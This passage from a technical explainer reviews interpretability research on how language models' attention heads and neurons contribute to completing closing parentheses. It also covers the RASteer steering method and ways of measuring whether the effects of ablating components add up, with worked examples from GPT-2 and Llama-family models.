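| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Of the 28 accuracies, 23 are within two percentage points of 0% or 100%. This is unsurprising because the prompts within a sub-task differ only in a three-digit number, so their margins are probably close together. A modest shift in them could turn almost every answer from wrong to right, so an accuracy of 0% doesn't mean that a model was far from the correct answer.

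The template also makes the task easier because no parenthesis in the prompt has been closed yet. A component that counted function names would do as well as one that tracked which parentheses are still open. Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, used more varied prompts in an earlier study of CodeLlama-7b. Their 168 prompts contained between 2 and 12 opening parentheses, some already closed, and used lists and sets as well as strings. The model got 88% right. All its errors were on prompts that needed three closing parentheses and had nine to eleven opening ones. It made no errors on prompts that needed four but had at most eight opening ones. Its accuracy seems to have depended more on how many parentheses it had to keep track of than on how many it had to produce.

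### How the scoring works

As with the full model, a component's logit for token $t$ is the dot product of its output $h$ at the last position with $u_t$:

$$l_t = h \cdot u_t$$

Researchers call this projection of an internal vector onto the vocabulary the logit lens. In the first of two tests on the result, Rai and colleagues compared the correct token with its three rivals, which are the other runs of closing parentheses. The component is correct on a prompt if $l_t$ for the correct token is at least as high as for each rival. Its accuracy on a sub-task is the share of prompts on which it is correct.

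The second test asks which tokens the component promotes at all. A component promotes a token if

$$l_t \geq 0.5 \times \max_{s} l_s$$

where $s$ ranges over the whole vocabulary. Recall is the share of prompts needing a certain token on which the component promotes it. Precision is the share of its promotions of that token that occur when the token is correct. For each token, half the prompts in this test need it, and the other half come evenly from the other three sub-tasks.

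The following logits are invented. They belong to a single head that gives the same output on every prompt within a sub-task.

| Closings needed | `)` | `))` | `)))` | `))))` | Highest in vocabulary | Correct? | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.0 | yes | `)` and `))` |
| Two | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.4 | yes | `))` and `)))` |
| Three | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 | yes | `))`, `)))` and `))))` |
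| Four | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | no | `)))` and `))))` |

The head is 100% accurate on three sub-tasks and 0% accurate on the fourth. Its precision for `))` can be calculated from six prompts that need two closings and two prompts from each of the other sub-tasks. The head promotes `))` on all six prompts that need two closings, but also on the two that need one and the two that need three, so its recall is 100% and its precision is 6/10, or 60%. The head can also promote the correct token without ranking it first. It never ranks `))))` first, yet its recall for that token is 100% and its precision is 75%.

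Three properties of these measures affect how much the results can show.

Neither test measures the size of a component's output. Multiplying every logit in the table by 0.01 would leave the accuracy, precision and recall unchanged, though the head would then have almost no influence on the model. Counting accurate and inaccurate heads therefore can't show which group has the larger total effect. A researcher would have to add up their direct contributions to find out.

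The promotion test can also make a component look unselective simply because it raises all logits by the same amount, which doesn't change the model's probabilities. If the head added an extra 2.0 to the logit of every token in the vocabulary, the four logits on prompts needing one closing would become 4.0, 3.2, 2.4 and 2.1. All of them exceed half the new maximum, so the head would count as promoting all four tokens.

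A component that promotes a token on every prompt has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, because half the test prompts need that token. A precision of around 50% is therefore the baseline for a component whose effect doesn't depend on the prompt.

### Few components generalise

Rai and colleagues set the bar for high accuracy at 70%. They interpreted a component that reaches it on more than one sub-task as the output end of a sound mechanism, and treated the rest as unreliable. These are the numbers of components that reached 70%:

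| Model | Heads in total | Heads, one sub-task | Heads, two or more | Neurons, one sub-task | Neurons, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 11 | 1 | 155 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 384 | 10 | 2 | 235 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 720 | 18 | 4 | 365 | 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 38 | 4 | 626 | 3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 1,024 | 27 | 7 | 852 | 6 |
| Llama2-7b | 1,024 | 18 | 2 | 391 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 1,024 | 23 | 4 | 1,893 | 2 |

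Across the seven models, only 24 of 5,520 heads generalise to two or more sub-tasks. One head in GPT-2 XL covers three sub-tasks and one in CodeLlama-7b covers all four. No neuron covers more than two. Rai and colleagues scored only the neurons most likely to matter, those whose fixed output vector places at least one of the four tokens among the 50 highest or 50 lowest in the vocabulary. (The paper's totals for neurons appear to be too low. It gives CodeLlama-7b 131,072 neurons, or 4,096 in each of its 32 layers, but also names neuron 9,695 of layer 27.)

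A head that always ranks the four tokens in the same order, regardless of the prompt, scores 100% on one sub-task and 0% on the others, so high accuracy on one sub-task can mean very little. Many heads in a large model barely respond to a prompt of this kind, and the table should therefore contain many more heads than it does. Only 34 of CodeLlama-7b's 1,024 heads reached 70% on any sub-task, so the researchers may have applied a further condition that is missing from the published rule.

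A narrow component isn't necessarily harmful. Suppose a head strongly favours `))))` when four closings are needed, and otherwise writes almost nothing but still ranks `))))` slightly above the other tokens. It would be accurate on only one sub-task, and so count as unreliable. But its contribution to the summed output would help on that sub-task and make no difference on the rest.

### A head that outperforms its model

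L30H0 (head 0 in layer 30) is the CodeLlama-7b head that covers all four sub-tasks. It was almost 100% accurate on each, while the full model averaged 96%. The comparison slightly favors the head, which only has to rank the correct token above three alternatives, while the model has to rank it above every other token in the vocabulary. Still, the result shows that one component near the end of the model carries nearly all the information needed to choose the correct token.

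In Llama2-7b, which CodeLlama-7b was developed from, the same head reached 70% only for two and three closings. On four closings, CodeLlama-7b scores 87% and Llama2-7b scores 1%. Further training on code may have extended what an existing head could do, but these two scores alone aren't enough to show that the head caused the improvement.

L30H0 attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open. In GPT-2 XL, L30H16, which covers three sub-tasks, attends to the first open parenthesis itself. In CodeLlama-7b, L30H2, which generalises to none of the sub-tasks, puts most of its attention on the marker at the start of the text and spreads the rest widely.

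But a head can attend to the right part of the prompt and still promote the wrong output. Miller and colleagues found that another CodeLlama-7b head, L27H24, attends much as L30H0 does, yet always promotes `))`. It was one of the two heads that contributed most to the correct token on prompts that need two closing parentheses, but it pushed the model towards the wrong answer on prompts that need three or four. They call this incorrect knowledge association, since the head appears to locate the relevant part of the prompt but links it to a fixed output.

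This makes it hard to treat sound and faulty components as the ends of separate mechanisms. Both heads may rely on the same earlier computation, in which case damaging it would affect both. They differ only in the last step, where L30H0's output varies with the prompt and L27H24's does not.

Miller and colleagues also measured each head's direct contribution to the difference between the correct token's logit and that of a fixed rival with one fewer parenthesis, such as a single `)` when the correct token has two. Most heads contributed towards the correct token, and only a few contributed against it, weakly. For two and three closings, the largest contributions against the correct token came from feed-forward layers. CodeLlama-7b answers most of these prompts correctly, so the balance may be different in models that fail. Still, a claim that faulty components outweigh sound ones needs this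 kind of measurement, and here it does not show many faulty heads.

### A neuron that changes sign

A neuron's output is its fixed vector $v$ times a coefficient $m$, so its logit for token $t$ is $m(v \cdot u_t)$. Changing the sign of $m$ reverses the ranking of the tokens by logit. Only the first and last of the four closing tokens in that ranking can therefore have the highest logit, so a neuron can be accurate on at most two sub-tasks.

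Neuron L19N11 in CodeLlama-7b can promote tokens from either end of its vector's token ranking. The tokens `)))` and `))))` are among the 50 ranked highest, and `)` is among the ten ranked lowest. On prompts that need four closing parentheses, the neuron's coefficient averages 1.29, so it promotes `))))`. On prompts that need only one, the coefficient averages −1.04, which reverses the ranking and promotes `)`. Earlier researchers often interpreted neurons by looking only at their highest-ranked tokens, which would have missed this neuron's role in promoting `)`.

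Such large negative coefficients depend on the model's design. A plain GeLU neuron, as in GPT-2, never outputs less than about −0.17. Neurons in the Llama family multiply two values computed from the residual stream, one of which can be strongly negative. GPT-2 neurons can still reverse their ranking, but only with a small output, which the accuracy measure would not reveal.

L19N11 also raises `)))` whenever it raises `))))`, because both tokens are on the same side of its vector. Rai and colleagues use the term "noisy promotion" for cases where a component raises the correct token along with one or more wrong ones. Other components must then separate the correct token from the wrong ones for the model to answer correctly.

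### Almost no component is selective

In all seven models, most heads and neurons had both low precision and low recall. A few had high recall, but none had high precision. So even the generalising heads tend to promote wrong tokens along with the right one, as the invented head does.

Rai and colleagues infer that a model's prediction emerges from the combined contributions of many unselective components. That fits the additive picture, in which small logit differences can add up to a clear prediction. But some of the missing precision may come from how the threshold treats a uniform rise in logits. The threshold is also demanding for closely related tokens, since a head could give `))))` a logit of 4.0 and `)))` a logit of 2.5, a decisive difference of 1.5, and still count as promoting both.

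### Strengthening the most reliable heads

If a sound mechanism is present but outweighed, making it stronger should correct the answer. Rai and colleagues turned this idea into a method called RASteer:

1. Sort the components by the number of sub-tasks on which they are at least 70% accurate.
2. Within each group, sort them by F1, a score that combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, averaged over the sub-tasks.
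3. Multiply the outputs of the top $k$ components by a factor $\alpha$ between 1.1 and 2.0 before adding them to the residual stream.

Each model's factor is the one that works best on the development prompts. RASteer strengthens the same components on every sub-task, since in practice nobody would know in advance how many parentheses a line needs. It strengthens them at every token position. Ranking components by recall or precision alone also worked, but F1 gave the best results overall.

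In GPT-2 XL, strengthening the top ten heads raised accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four closings. Five heads were enough for three closings, whereas strengthening 60 neurons did not help. With the top 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on every sub-task, except GPT-2 Small on four closings. Strengthening neurons alone did little or nothing, particularly in the smaller models. Rai and colleagues suggest this is because neurons can serve only two sub-tasks and may need other components to act with them.

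RASteer failed on GPT-2 Small but worked on GPT-2 Medium, even though each model has only one head that is at least 70% accurate on four closings. The top 60 heads of the two models also had similar F1 scores, so GPT-2 Small's heads don't seem to be unusually noisy. Rai and colleagues conclude that some factor they haven't explored must be responsible for the failure.

### The heads behind the repair

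The list of accurate heads casts some doubt on the idea that RASteer works by strengthening sound mechanisms. No model has more than seven heads that generalise, so the top ten always include heads that are unreliable by the researchers' criterion. The top 60 include heads that don't reach 70% on any sub-task, since no model has more than 42 that do.

The problem is clearest for four closings in Llama2-7b and GPT-2 Medium. Both models went from almost complete failure to about 100% accuracy, yet none of their generalising heads is accurate on that sub-task. Llama2-7b has two such heads, one accurate for one and two closings and the other for two and three. GPT-2 Medium also has two, one accurate for one and two closings and the other for one and three. The repair must therefore have involved something besides strengthening heads that both generalise and are accurate for four closings.

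Some of the narrower heads in the ranking may have produced the improvement. A head can also help without being accurate. If it gives `)` a logit of 3.0, `))))` a logit of 2.0 and `)))` zero, it gets a four-closing prompt wrong on its own, but it raises `))))` by 2.0 relative to `)))`, the model's most likely wrong answer. Other components can offset the high logit on `)`. Strengthening a head may also change what later components compute. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the accuracy figures.

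GPT-2 XL's results on three closing parentheses support the researchers' account most clearly. Three of the model's four generalising heads are accurate on that sub-task, and strengthening the top five heads was enough to repair its performance there.

### Effects on general coding and arithmetic

To check whether improving performance on parentheses harmed the models' other abilities, Rai and colleagues tested three models on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 Python problems, while strengthening the 20 heads ranked highest on the parentheses task. They left out the GPT-2 models, which can't solve any of the problems.

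| Model | Before | After | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 30.48% | 29.87% | 1 fewer |
| Llama2-7b | 11.58% | 17.07% | 9 more |
| Pythia-6.9b | 10.36% | 10.97% | 1 more |

With up to 60 heads, CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b lost between 1 and 1.5 percentage points. The method had little effect on general coding ability in these two models and improved it in Llama2-7b. But HumanEval checks whether programs pass tests and doesn't count unbalanced parentheses, so the gain could have come from better syntax or from something else those heads do.

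The researchers also tried the method on arithmetic problems such as `23+45=`, using all four operations, operands of at most 500 and answers in the same range. They used GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9b and Llama3-8b, which encode each answer as a single token. Arithmetic has no equivalent of the four sub-tasks, so they ranked heads by recall alone and strengthened the top 30.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
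|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 17.50% → 17.50% | 19.66% → 23.66% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 25.41% → 31.66% | 0.00% → 2.50% | 14.41% → 34.66% | 19.91% → 34.75% |
| Llama3-8b | 82.33% → 84.33% | 87.91% → 88.00% | 74.08% → 80.08% | 78.16% → 79.91% |

The largest arithmetic gain, 20.25 percentage points for multiplication in Pythia-6.9b, more than doubled the model's accuracy. Most other gains were small, and GPT-2 XL still couldn't add or subtract. Completing parentheses requires a choice among a few closely related tokens, so a head that tracks the prompt at all can change the result. A sum has hundreds of possible answers, and strengthening heads can't help much if no head promotes the right answer. The arithmetic results suggest that some models have useful information they don't fully use, but they give no reason to expect improvements as large as those for parentheses.

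### From a successful repair to the cause of the error

Multiplying a head's output by a constant adds no new information, so when this corrects an answer, the output must already have contained something useful that only needed to be larger. GPT-2 XL therefore had some means of handling three closings, even though its accuracy was 0%.

Correcting an error by strengthening a component doesn't show what caused the error. In the earlier four-head example, scaling the sound head by 1.3 corrected the answer because it overcame three faulty heads that together subtracted 2.4. It would have worked equally well if the 2.4 had come from a general preference for shorter runs of parentheses, spread thinly over thousands of neurons. It would also have worked if the sound head had simply been too weak.

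A more direct approach would be to ablate the faulty components and check whether the model then answers correctly. Miller and colleagues proposed suppressing heads such as L27H24 as future work, but Rai and colleagues strengthened reliable heads and report no such ablation. Even a successful ablation would need careful interpretation, because removing L27H24 should help when the answer is three or four closing parentheses but hurt when it is two.

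The choice of heads needs its own test. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited component was necessary or the best place to edit. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give an example using a method that makes the language model Alpaca-7B's answers more truthful by adding fixed vectors to the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The method picks the heads whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones. With vectors computed in the usual way, these 16 heads worked much better than 16 random ones.

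Wang and Veitch then trained the edits to be as effective as possible. The chosen heads now did about as well as fine-tuning across all heads, but random sets of 16 heads often did just as well, so this performance was not good evidence that the chosen heads were the source of truthfulness. The researchers also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them were each sufficient alone, and none of these five had scored highly in the original selection.

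RASteer can only enlarge or leave alone what a head already writes, while a trained vector can introduce something new. Random heads are therefore less likely to succeed under RASteer than under a trained edit, and Wang and Veitch's first comparison, with the simpler vectors, did favour the chosen heads. But Rai and colleagues don't report strengthening random heads by the same factors, and without that control we can't know how much RASteer's ranking matters. The best comparison would use random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones, since generalising heads tend to lie deep in the model.

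### When a different ranking finds different heads

Rai and colleagues compared their ranking with one based on circuits. To find the circuits, they used counterfactual ablation on prompts that a model completed correctly. They replaced one head's activation at a time with its activation on a version of the prompt with an extra opening parenthesis. A head ranked highly if this made the correct token less likely or the correct token for the altered prompt more likely. This method identifies heads that affect the answer by any route, including heads that only pass information to later ones.

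Strengthening the heads from this ranking worked about as well as RASteer in the models with more than a billion parameters. In the three smaller GPT-2 models, strengthening even the top 60 heads did not improve performance on four closings, and accuracy fell as more heads were added. The comparison somewhat favored RASteer, which could use training prompts from all four sub-tasks. The circuit method needs prompts that the model gets right, so it had no circuits for four closings in any GPT-2 model. This can't fully explain the smaller models' results, because GPT-2 XL and Llama2-7b also lacked circuits for four closings and still improved.

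A further experiment on GPT-2 Medium points to another reason. Strengthening RASteer's top ten heads gave about 100% accuracy on four closings. When the researchers also strengthened five heads that the circuit method had found to matter at earlier token positions, accuracy fell to 4%. With ten such heads, it fell to nearly zero.

A head's output at an earlier position adds nothing directly to the logits at the last position, and can affect the answer only if a later head attends to that earlier position. If the five heads did their damage from earlier positions, as the researchers believe, a sum of direct contributions would have predicted no change. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that strengthening heads can alter later computation. It also shows that strengthening a component can do harm even when that component is important for the correct answer, perhaps because later components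 receive a signal outside the normal range.

This doesn't settle whether the effects of strengthening different heads add up. Strengthening the five heads might lower the margin by the same amount whether or not the other ten are also strengthened. Accuracy can't be used to test this, because it starts at 0% in GPT-2 Medium and can't fall when only the five are strengthened. Measuring the margin under each change alone and under both together would settle it.

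The heads that appeared in both rankings were enough to repair some models but not others. Rai and colleagues took the smallest set of top RASteer heads that repaired each model and compared it with the top heads from the circuit ranking. The overlap ranged from 20% to 100%. In CodeLlama-7b, it took five heads from either ranking to reach 100% accuracy, but the three heads in both were enough. The shared heads were also sufficient in Llama2-7b. In Pythia-6.9b, the two sets of five shared only one head, which had no effect on its own, while the other four from either set raised accuracy to about 100%.

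Rai and colleagues take the success of two disjoint sets of heads as a sign of redundant mechanisms in Pythia-6.9b. But the model already completed 83% of these prompts correctly, so each set only had to fix the other 17%. If the correct token lost narrowly on those prompts, any group of heads that added enough to its logit would have fixed them. Both sets could then succeed without either being a complete mechanism for balancing parentheses. Under either reading, the errors can't be explained by a sound but weak mechanism located in only one of the sets.

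### The assumption that contributions add

The researchers acknowledge that their synthetic prompts may have made RASteer look more effective than it is. The test prompts change the numbers but keep the same code, so they don't test whether a repair would still work if the function names changed, some parentheses were already closed, or the line were longer. Miller and colleagues' prompts vary in all these ways, so they would be a natural next test.

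Rai and colleagues also state that they assume a simple additive model of the logits, which may overlook mechanisms that actively suppress noise. They regard RASteer's success as support for the assumption. It is at least what the assumption would lead us to expect. If $s_c$ is head $c$'s direct contribution to the difference between the correct token and a fixed rival, then multiplying the outputs of a set of heads $K$ by $\alpha$ should change that difference by

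$$\Delta = (\alpha - 1)\sum_{c \in K} s_c$$

as long as the final normalisation stays fixed and no later component responds. Suppose the chosen heads contribute 2.0 in total and the correct token trails by 0.8. A factor of 1.5 would add 1.0, and the model would answer correctly by 0.2. Since RASteer's factor never exceeds 2.0, direct contributions alone could repair an error only if the correct token trailed by no more than the chosen heads already contributed.

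However, RASteer changes the heads' outputs at every position, which also changes the inputs to later heads and neurons. An answer could become correct because the direct contributions grew, because a later component worked better, or both. Comparing the measured change in each logit difference with $\Delta$ would show how much of the improvement the direct contributions explain. Rai and colleagues report only the resulting accuracy, which doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

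## Measuring whether the effects of components add

To test whether effects add, a researcher changes components separately and together, and compares the results on a continuous measure. For ablation, the procedure is:

1. Choose a continuous measure, such as the correct token's logit minus that of one fixed rival.
2. Ablate each component alone and record how far the measure falls.
3. Ablate the components together, with the same replacement values.
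4. Subtract the sum of the separate falls from the joint fall.
5. Repeat the test on random sets of the same size.

### The interaction between two components

Let $E(M)$ be the amount by which ablating a set $M$ lowers the margin. The interaction between components A and B is

$$I(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

Suppose a model has a margin of 2.0, which falls to 1.8 when A is ablated, 1.9 when B is ablated, and 0.5 when both are ablated. Then $E(A) = 0.2$, $E(B) = 0.1$ and $E(A,B) = 1.5$, so the interaction is $1.5 - 0.2 - 0.1 = 1.2$. Each component seems to matter little when ablated alone, but ablating both removes three quarters of the margin.

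If both components support the correct answer, a positive interaction suggests that either can partly replace the other. A negative interaction suggests that the two separate effects both include the same loss. In the earlier example, where one head passed on 0.5 from another, the interaction is −0.5.

The signs reverse for faulty components. Suppose two heads contribute to the same error, and each contributes more when the other is missing. Ablating either one alone might raise the margin by 0.1, and ablating both might raise it by 1.0. The effects are then −0.1, −0.1 and −1.0, and the interaction is −0.8. A researcher who ablated only one of these heads would wrongly conclude that it had little to do with the error.

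Ablating random sets of the same size shows whether removing that many components would break additivity regardless of which ones are chosen. But most heads matter little for any one task, and a set of heads that do nothing passes the test trivially, because the sum of their individual effects and their joint effect are both zero. A stricter control would use heads from the same layers as the heads being studied, with individual effects of about the same size.

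### Interactions in larger sets

Pairs don't always reveal an interaction. Suppose any one of three heads is enough to keep the margin at 2.0, and without all three it falls to zero. Ablating one or two of them has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero. The interaction appears only at the third order:

$$I(A,B,C) = E(A,B,C) - E(A,B) - E(A,C) - E(B,C) + E(A) + E(B) + E(C)$$

In this case it is 2.0. The general formula for a set $T$ alternates signs over all its subsets $R$:

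$$I(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|} E(R)$$

With $I(A) = E(A)$ for a single component, the joint effect of any set is exactly the sum of the interactions of all its nonempty subsets:

$$E(M) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq M} I(T)$$

This holds for any model, since it only rearranges the definitions. Effects add up on a set if the terms involving two or more components are all zero or cancel out. A set of 11 heads has 2,047 terms, so researchers usually measure only the total excess, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects.

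### Eleven heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known example of such an excess comes from the indirect object task, in which the model should complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name.

Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small in 2023. Its three primary heads, called name movers, attend from the end of the sentence to the correct name and raise its logit. The circuit also includes eight backup name movers, which contribute much more when the primary heads are removed. This compensation is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues described it more generally in 2023 as the Hydra effect, and Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to LayerNorm in 2024.

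In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used zero ablation to measure how far the effects of these 11 heads are from adding up. The intact model's margin was 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The joint effect of all 11 heads is almost twice the sum of their individual effects. The effects of a random set with the same number of heads were approximately additive, but Gong and colleagues don't give the figures, and they didn't match the set on anything else.

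Within each group, the effects nearly add up. If we treat each group as a single component, the interaction between them is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30, or 0.72. A researcher who tested only the primary heads would have found nearly additive effects and missed that other heads compensate for their loss.

The direct contributions show how much compensation took place:

| Source | Intact | Primary heads ablated | Change |
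|---|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Whole model's margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

If nothing had compensated, the margin would have fallen to about 0.05. Gong and colleagues attribute the small loss to the backup heads, but by their figures the other 133 heads recovered just as much. Some of that recovery probably comes from heads that normally push against the correct name and push less when the primary heads are gone. One such head, L10H7, repeatedly ranked among the eight heads whose direct contribution rose most.

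### Why a dormant backup looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues use a small construction to show why the usual importance scores can miss a backup. Suppose the support for the correct name is

$$q + (1-q)\,b$$

where $q$ is 1 if the primary heads are present and 0 if they aren't, and $b$ is the activation of a backup head, here 1. In the intact model, $q = 1$ and the backup's term is multiplied by zero. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and the gradient of the output with respect to $b$ is also zero.

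An irrelevant head, whose output nothing later in the model uses, can also have an activation of 1. Its ablation effect and gradient are zero, like the backup's. Any score that depends only on a head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model is therefore the same for both heads. Once the primary heads are removed, $q = 0$ and the support for the correct name equals $b$. Ablating the backup then removes all of that support, while ablating the irrelevant head still has no effect.

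Real backups aren't fully dormant. L10H6, for example, directly adds 0.07 to the margin in the intact model and 0.21 without the primary heads. It also gives 29% of its attention to the correct name in the intact model, so someone who knows what a name mover does could recognize its role there. Ranking the candidate heads by their attention to the correct name separates backups from other heads very well, and so does ranking them by how closely their output size varies with that of the primary heads. The proof therefore rules out a class of importance scores as a way to find backups in the intact model, but leaves other ways open.

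### Ranking heads by how much their effect grows

Conditional co-ablation compares each head's effect before and after removing a chosen set $S$, here the three primary heads. In the example with a margin of 2.0, ablating B lowers the margin by 0.1 when A is present and by 1.3 when A has been removed. The difference of 1.2 equals the interaction between A and B.

With more heads in $S$, the growth in a head's effect is the sum of all the interactions that link it to members of $S$. If $S$ contains heads $s$ and $t$, then for a candidate head $u$:

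$$[E(u,s,t) - E(s,t)] - E(u) = I(u,s) + I(u,t) + I(u,s,t)$$

A researcher can get this total without measuring each term separately, but terms of opposite sign can cancel. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, the method takes 283 runs over the prompts, not counting the run of the intact model. Measuring every pair of a candidate and a primary head would take 567 runs and still miss the higher-order terms.

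Gong and colleagues apply the comparison to the logits of the whole vocabulary. If an ablation changes token $t$'s logit by $v_t$, they measure the size of the change as

$$V(v) = \sum_t p_t\,(v_t - \bar{v})^2$$

where $p_t$ is the token's probability in the intact model and $\bar{v}$ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. A shift that raises every logit equally counts as zero, and changes to very unlikely tokens hardly count. A head's score is $V$ for its effect after the removal of $S$, minus $V$ for its effect in the intact model, averaged over prompts. Because $V$ ignores direction, a high score means that a head has become more influential, which isn't the same as becoming more helpful.

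The researchers scored several rankings by how often a backup ranked above another head (ROC-AUC), where guessing scores 0.5.

| Heads ranked by | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removal of the primary heads | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect | 0.941 |
| Attention to the correct name in the intact model | 0.96 |

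Some heads have large effects whether or not the primary heads are there, so looking only at the damaged model isn't enough. Subtracting each head's effect in the intact model removes these heads from the top of the ranking. Even so, only four of the eight backups were in the top eight, and about six were in the top 20. Dividing the two effects instead gave a score of 0.984 and put all eight backups in the top 20, but Gong and colleagues preferred the difference because it is linked exactly to the interaction terms.

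### Controls for damage, depth and labels

Removing any important heads might make others more influential. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the primary heads in damage to the margin, size of the change in the logits, and average layer. Ranking candidate heads by how much their influence grew after these sets were removed scored only about 0.40 on new prompts, compared with about 0.94 on the same prompts when the primary heads were removed. Removing unrelated heads along with the primary ones also weakened the ranking, which scored 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four.

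Depth could have been another shortcut, since all eight backups are in the last three layers. Among only the heads in those layers, the score fell slightly to 0.909, compared with 0.691 for the heads' effects in the intact model.

A third concern is that Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the primary heads, so any method that did the same would have an advantage. Gong and colleagues therefore built another reference set from attention patterns, copying behaviour and direct contributions in the intact model. Three of its five dormant heads were among the original eight. Growth in effect scored 0.983 on this set, compared with 0.444 for effect in the intact model, so the choice of labels doesn't seem to explain the result.

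### Whether the backups carry the repair

A backup head's effect could grow even if its output did not change when the primary heads were ablated. To isolate the backups' response, Gong and colleagues ablated the primary heads and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response supports the answer. The response is also gradual. As the researchers scaled the primary heads down from full strength to zero, the average drop in margin from ablating a backup rose steadily from 0.047 to 0.104, while for random heads it stayed near zero.

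Holding the top eight heads from the growth ranking at their intact outputs reduced performance by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads (standard deviation 0.37). But a large drop in this test doesn't identify backups, because freezing the top eight heads from the best intact gradient method reduced performance by 1.36, and none of them was a documented backup.

The researchers ran two further tests of whether the top eight heads could take the place of the documented backups. First, they ablated the top eight along with the primary heads. The margin on a typical prompt differed by 0.99 from its value with the documented 11 ablated. With eight random heads instead, the difference was 1.24, so the top eight match the documented backups only loosely on this measure. Second, they ablated everything outside the primary circuit and measured the gap between the circuit's response to losing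 the primary heads and the full model's response. Adding the top eight heads to the circuit cut this gap from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding eight heads chosen by their effect after removal cut it to 0.18, although only one of those eight was a documented backup.

The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. Across 12 tests with different primary heads and prompts, growth in effect correlated with measured repair at only 0.12 on average, though the correlation was positive in 11 of them. In all eight models tested outside the GPT-2 family, ablating the heads the method ranked highest along with the primary induction heads did more damage than ablating random heads. But the best intact gradient method did slightly better on average, with 6.9 times the damage from random heads, compared with 6.7 times for this method. So far, the method has shown a large advantage over intact scores on only one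 task, in GPT-2 small.

### One set of heads with interactions of both signs

Whether the joint effect of ablating a set of components exceeds the sum of its parts' separate effects can depend on how a researcher divides the set. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* gives an example with a group of 30 heads in GPT-2 small, five of which are induction heads. It measures how much better the model predicts a sequence of 128 random tokens the second time the sequence appears. It ablates each head by replacing the head's output with its average, and reports effects as percentages of the intact model's improvement.

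| Heads ablated | Improvement lost |
|---|---|
| 5 induction heads | 60.8% |
| L4H11, which attends to the preceding token | 1.9% |
| 24 other heads | 13.5% |
| L4H11 and the 24 others | 72.9% |
| All 30 | 94.7% |

The effects of the three parts, measured separately, sum to 76.2%, below the joint effect of 94.7%. If we instead divide the group into the induction heads and the other 25, the two effects sum to 133.7%, above the joint effect. The second sum is higher because it includes the interaction of +57.5 points between L4H11 and the 24 others. Neither sum includes the interaction of −39.0 points between those 25 and the induction heads.

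The positive interaction may arise because several heads outside the five can record the preceding token at each position, so the model loses that information only when most of them are removed. The negative interaction is consistent with a path that runs through both parts, because the induction heads rely on that information.

The negative interaction is partly due to how the effects are measured. The model can't lose much more than 100% of its improvement, so the combined effect of two parts with individual effects of 60.8% and 72.9% was almost certain to be less than their sum. This limit doesn't explain the positive interaction, but the effect of the 24 other heads on their own is hard to distinguish from that of random heads. Random sets with the same number of heads per layer have a median effect of 5.6% and a maximum of 36.1%.

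The same division gives the opposite result in GPT-2 Medium. The drop is 4.7% for its five induction heads and 75.4% for the rest of their group, but 93.4% for the whole group, which is more than the 80.1% sum of the two parts. Induction heads therefore do not always interact negatively with the heads around them.

### A model whose effects must add

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the indirect object task. Each sequence presents two names and repeats one, and the model has to produce the other. With six names, there are only 60 possible sequences. A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%, but one with two heads solved the task perfectly, despite having no feed-forward neurons or normalisation.

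Adhikari projected each head's output onto the sum and the difference of the two names' embeddings. One head mostly raised the logits of both names, and the other mostly raised the correct name's logit and lowered the repeated name's. Suppose, for illustration, that the first head adds 3 to both logits, while the second adds 2 to the correct name's and subtracts 2 from the repeated name's. Together they add 5 to the correct name's logit, 1 to the repeated name's, and 0 to those of names that aren't in the sequence.

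| Correct name compared with | Without first head | Without second head | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| the repeated name | loses 0 | loses 4 | loses 4 |
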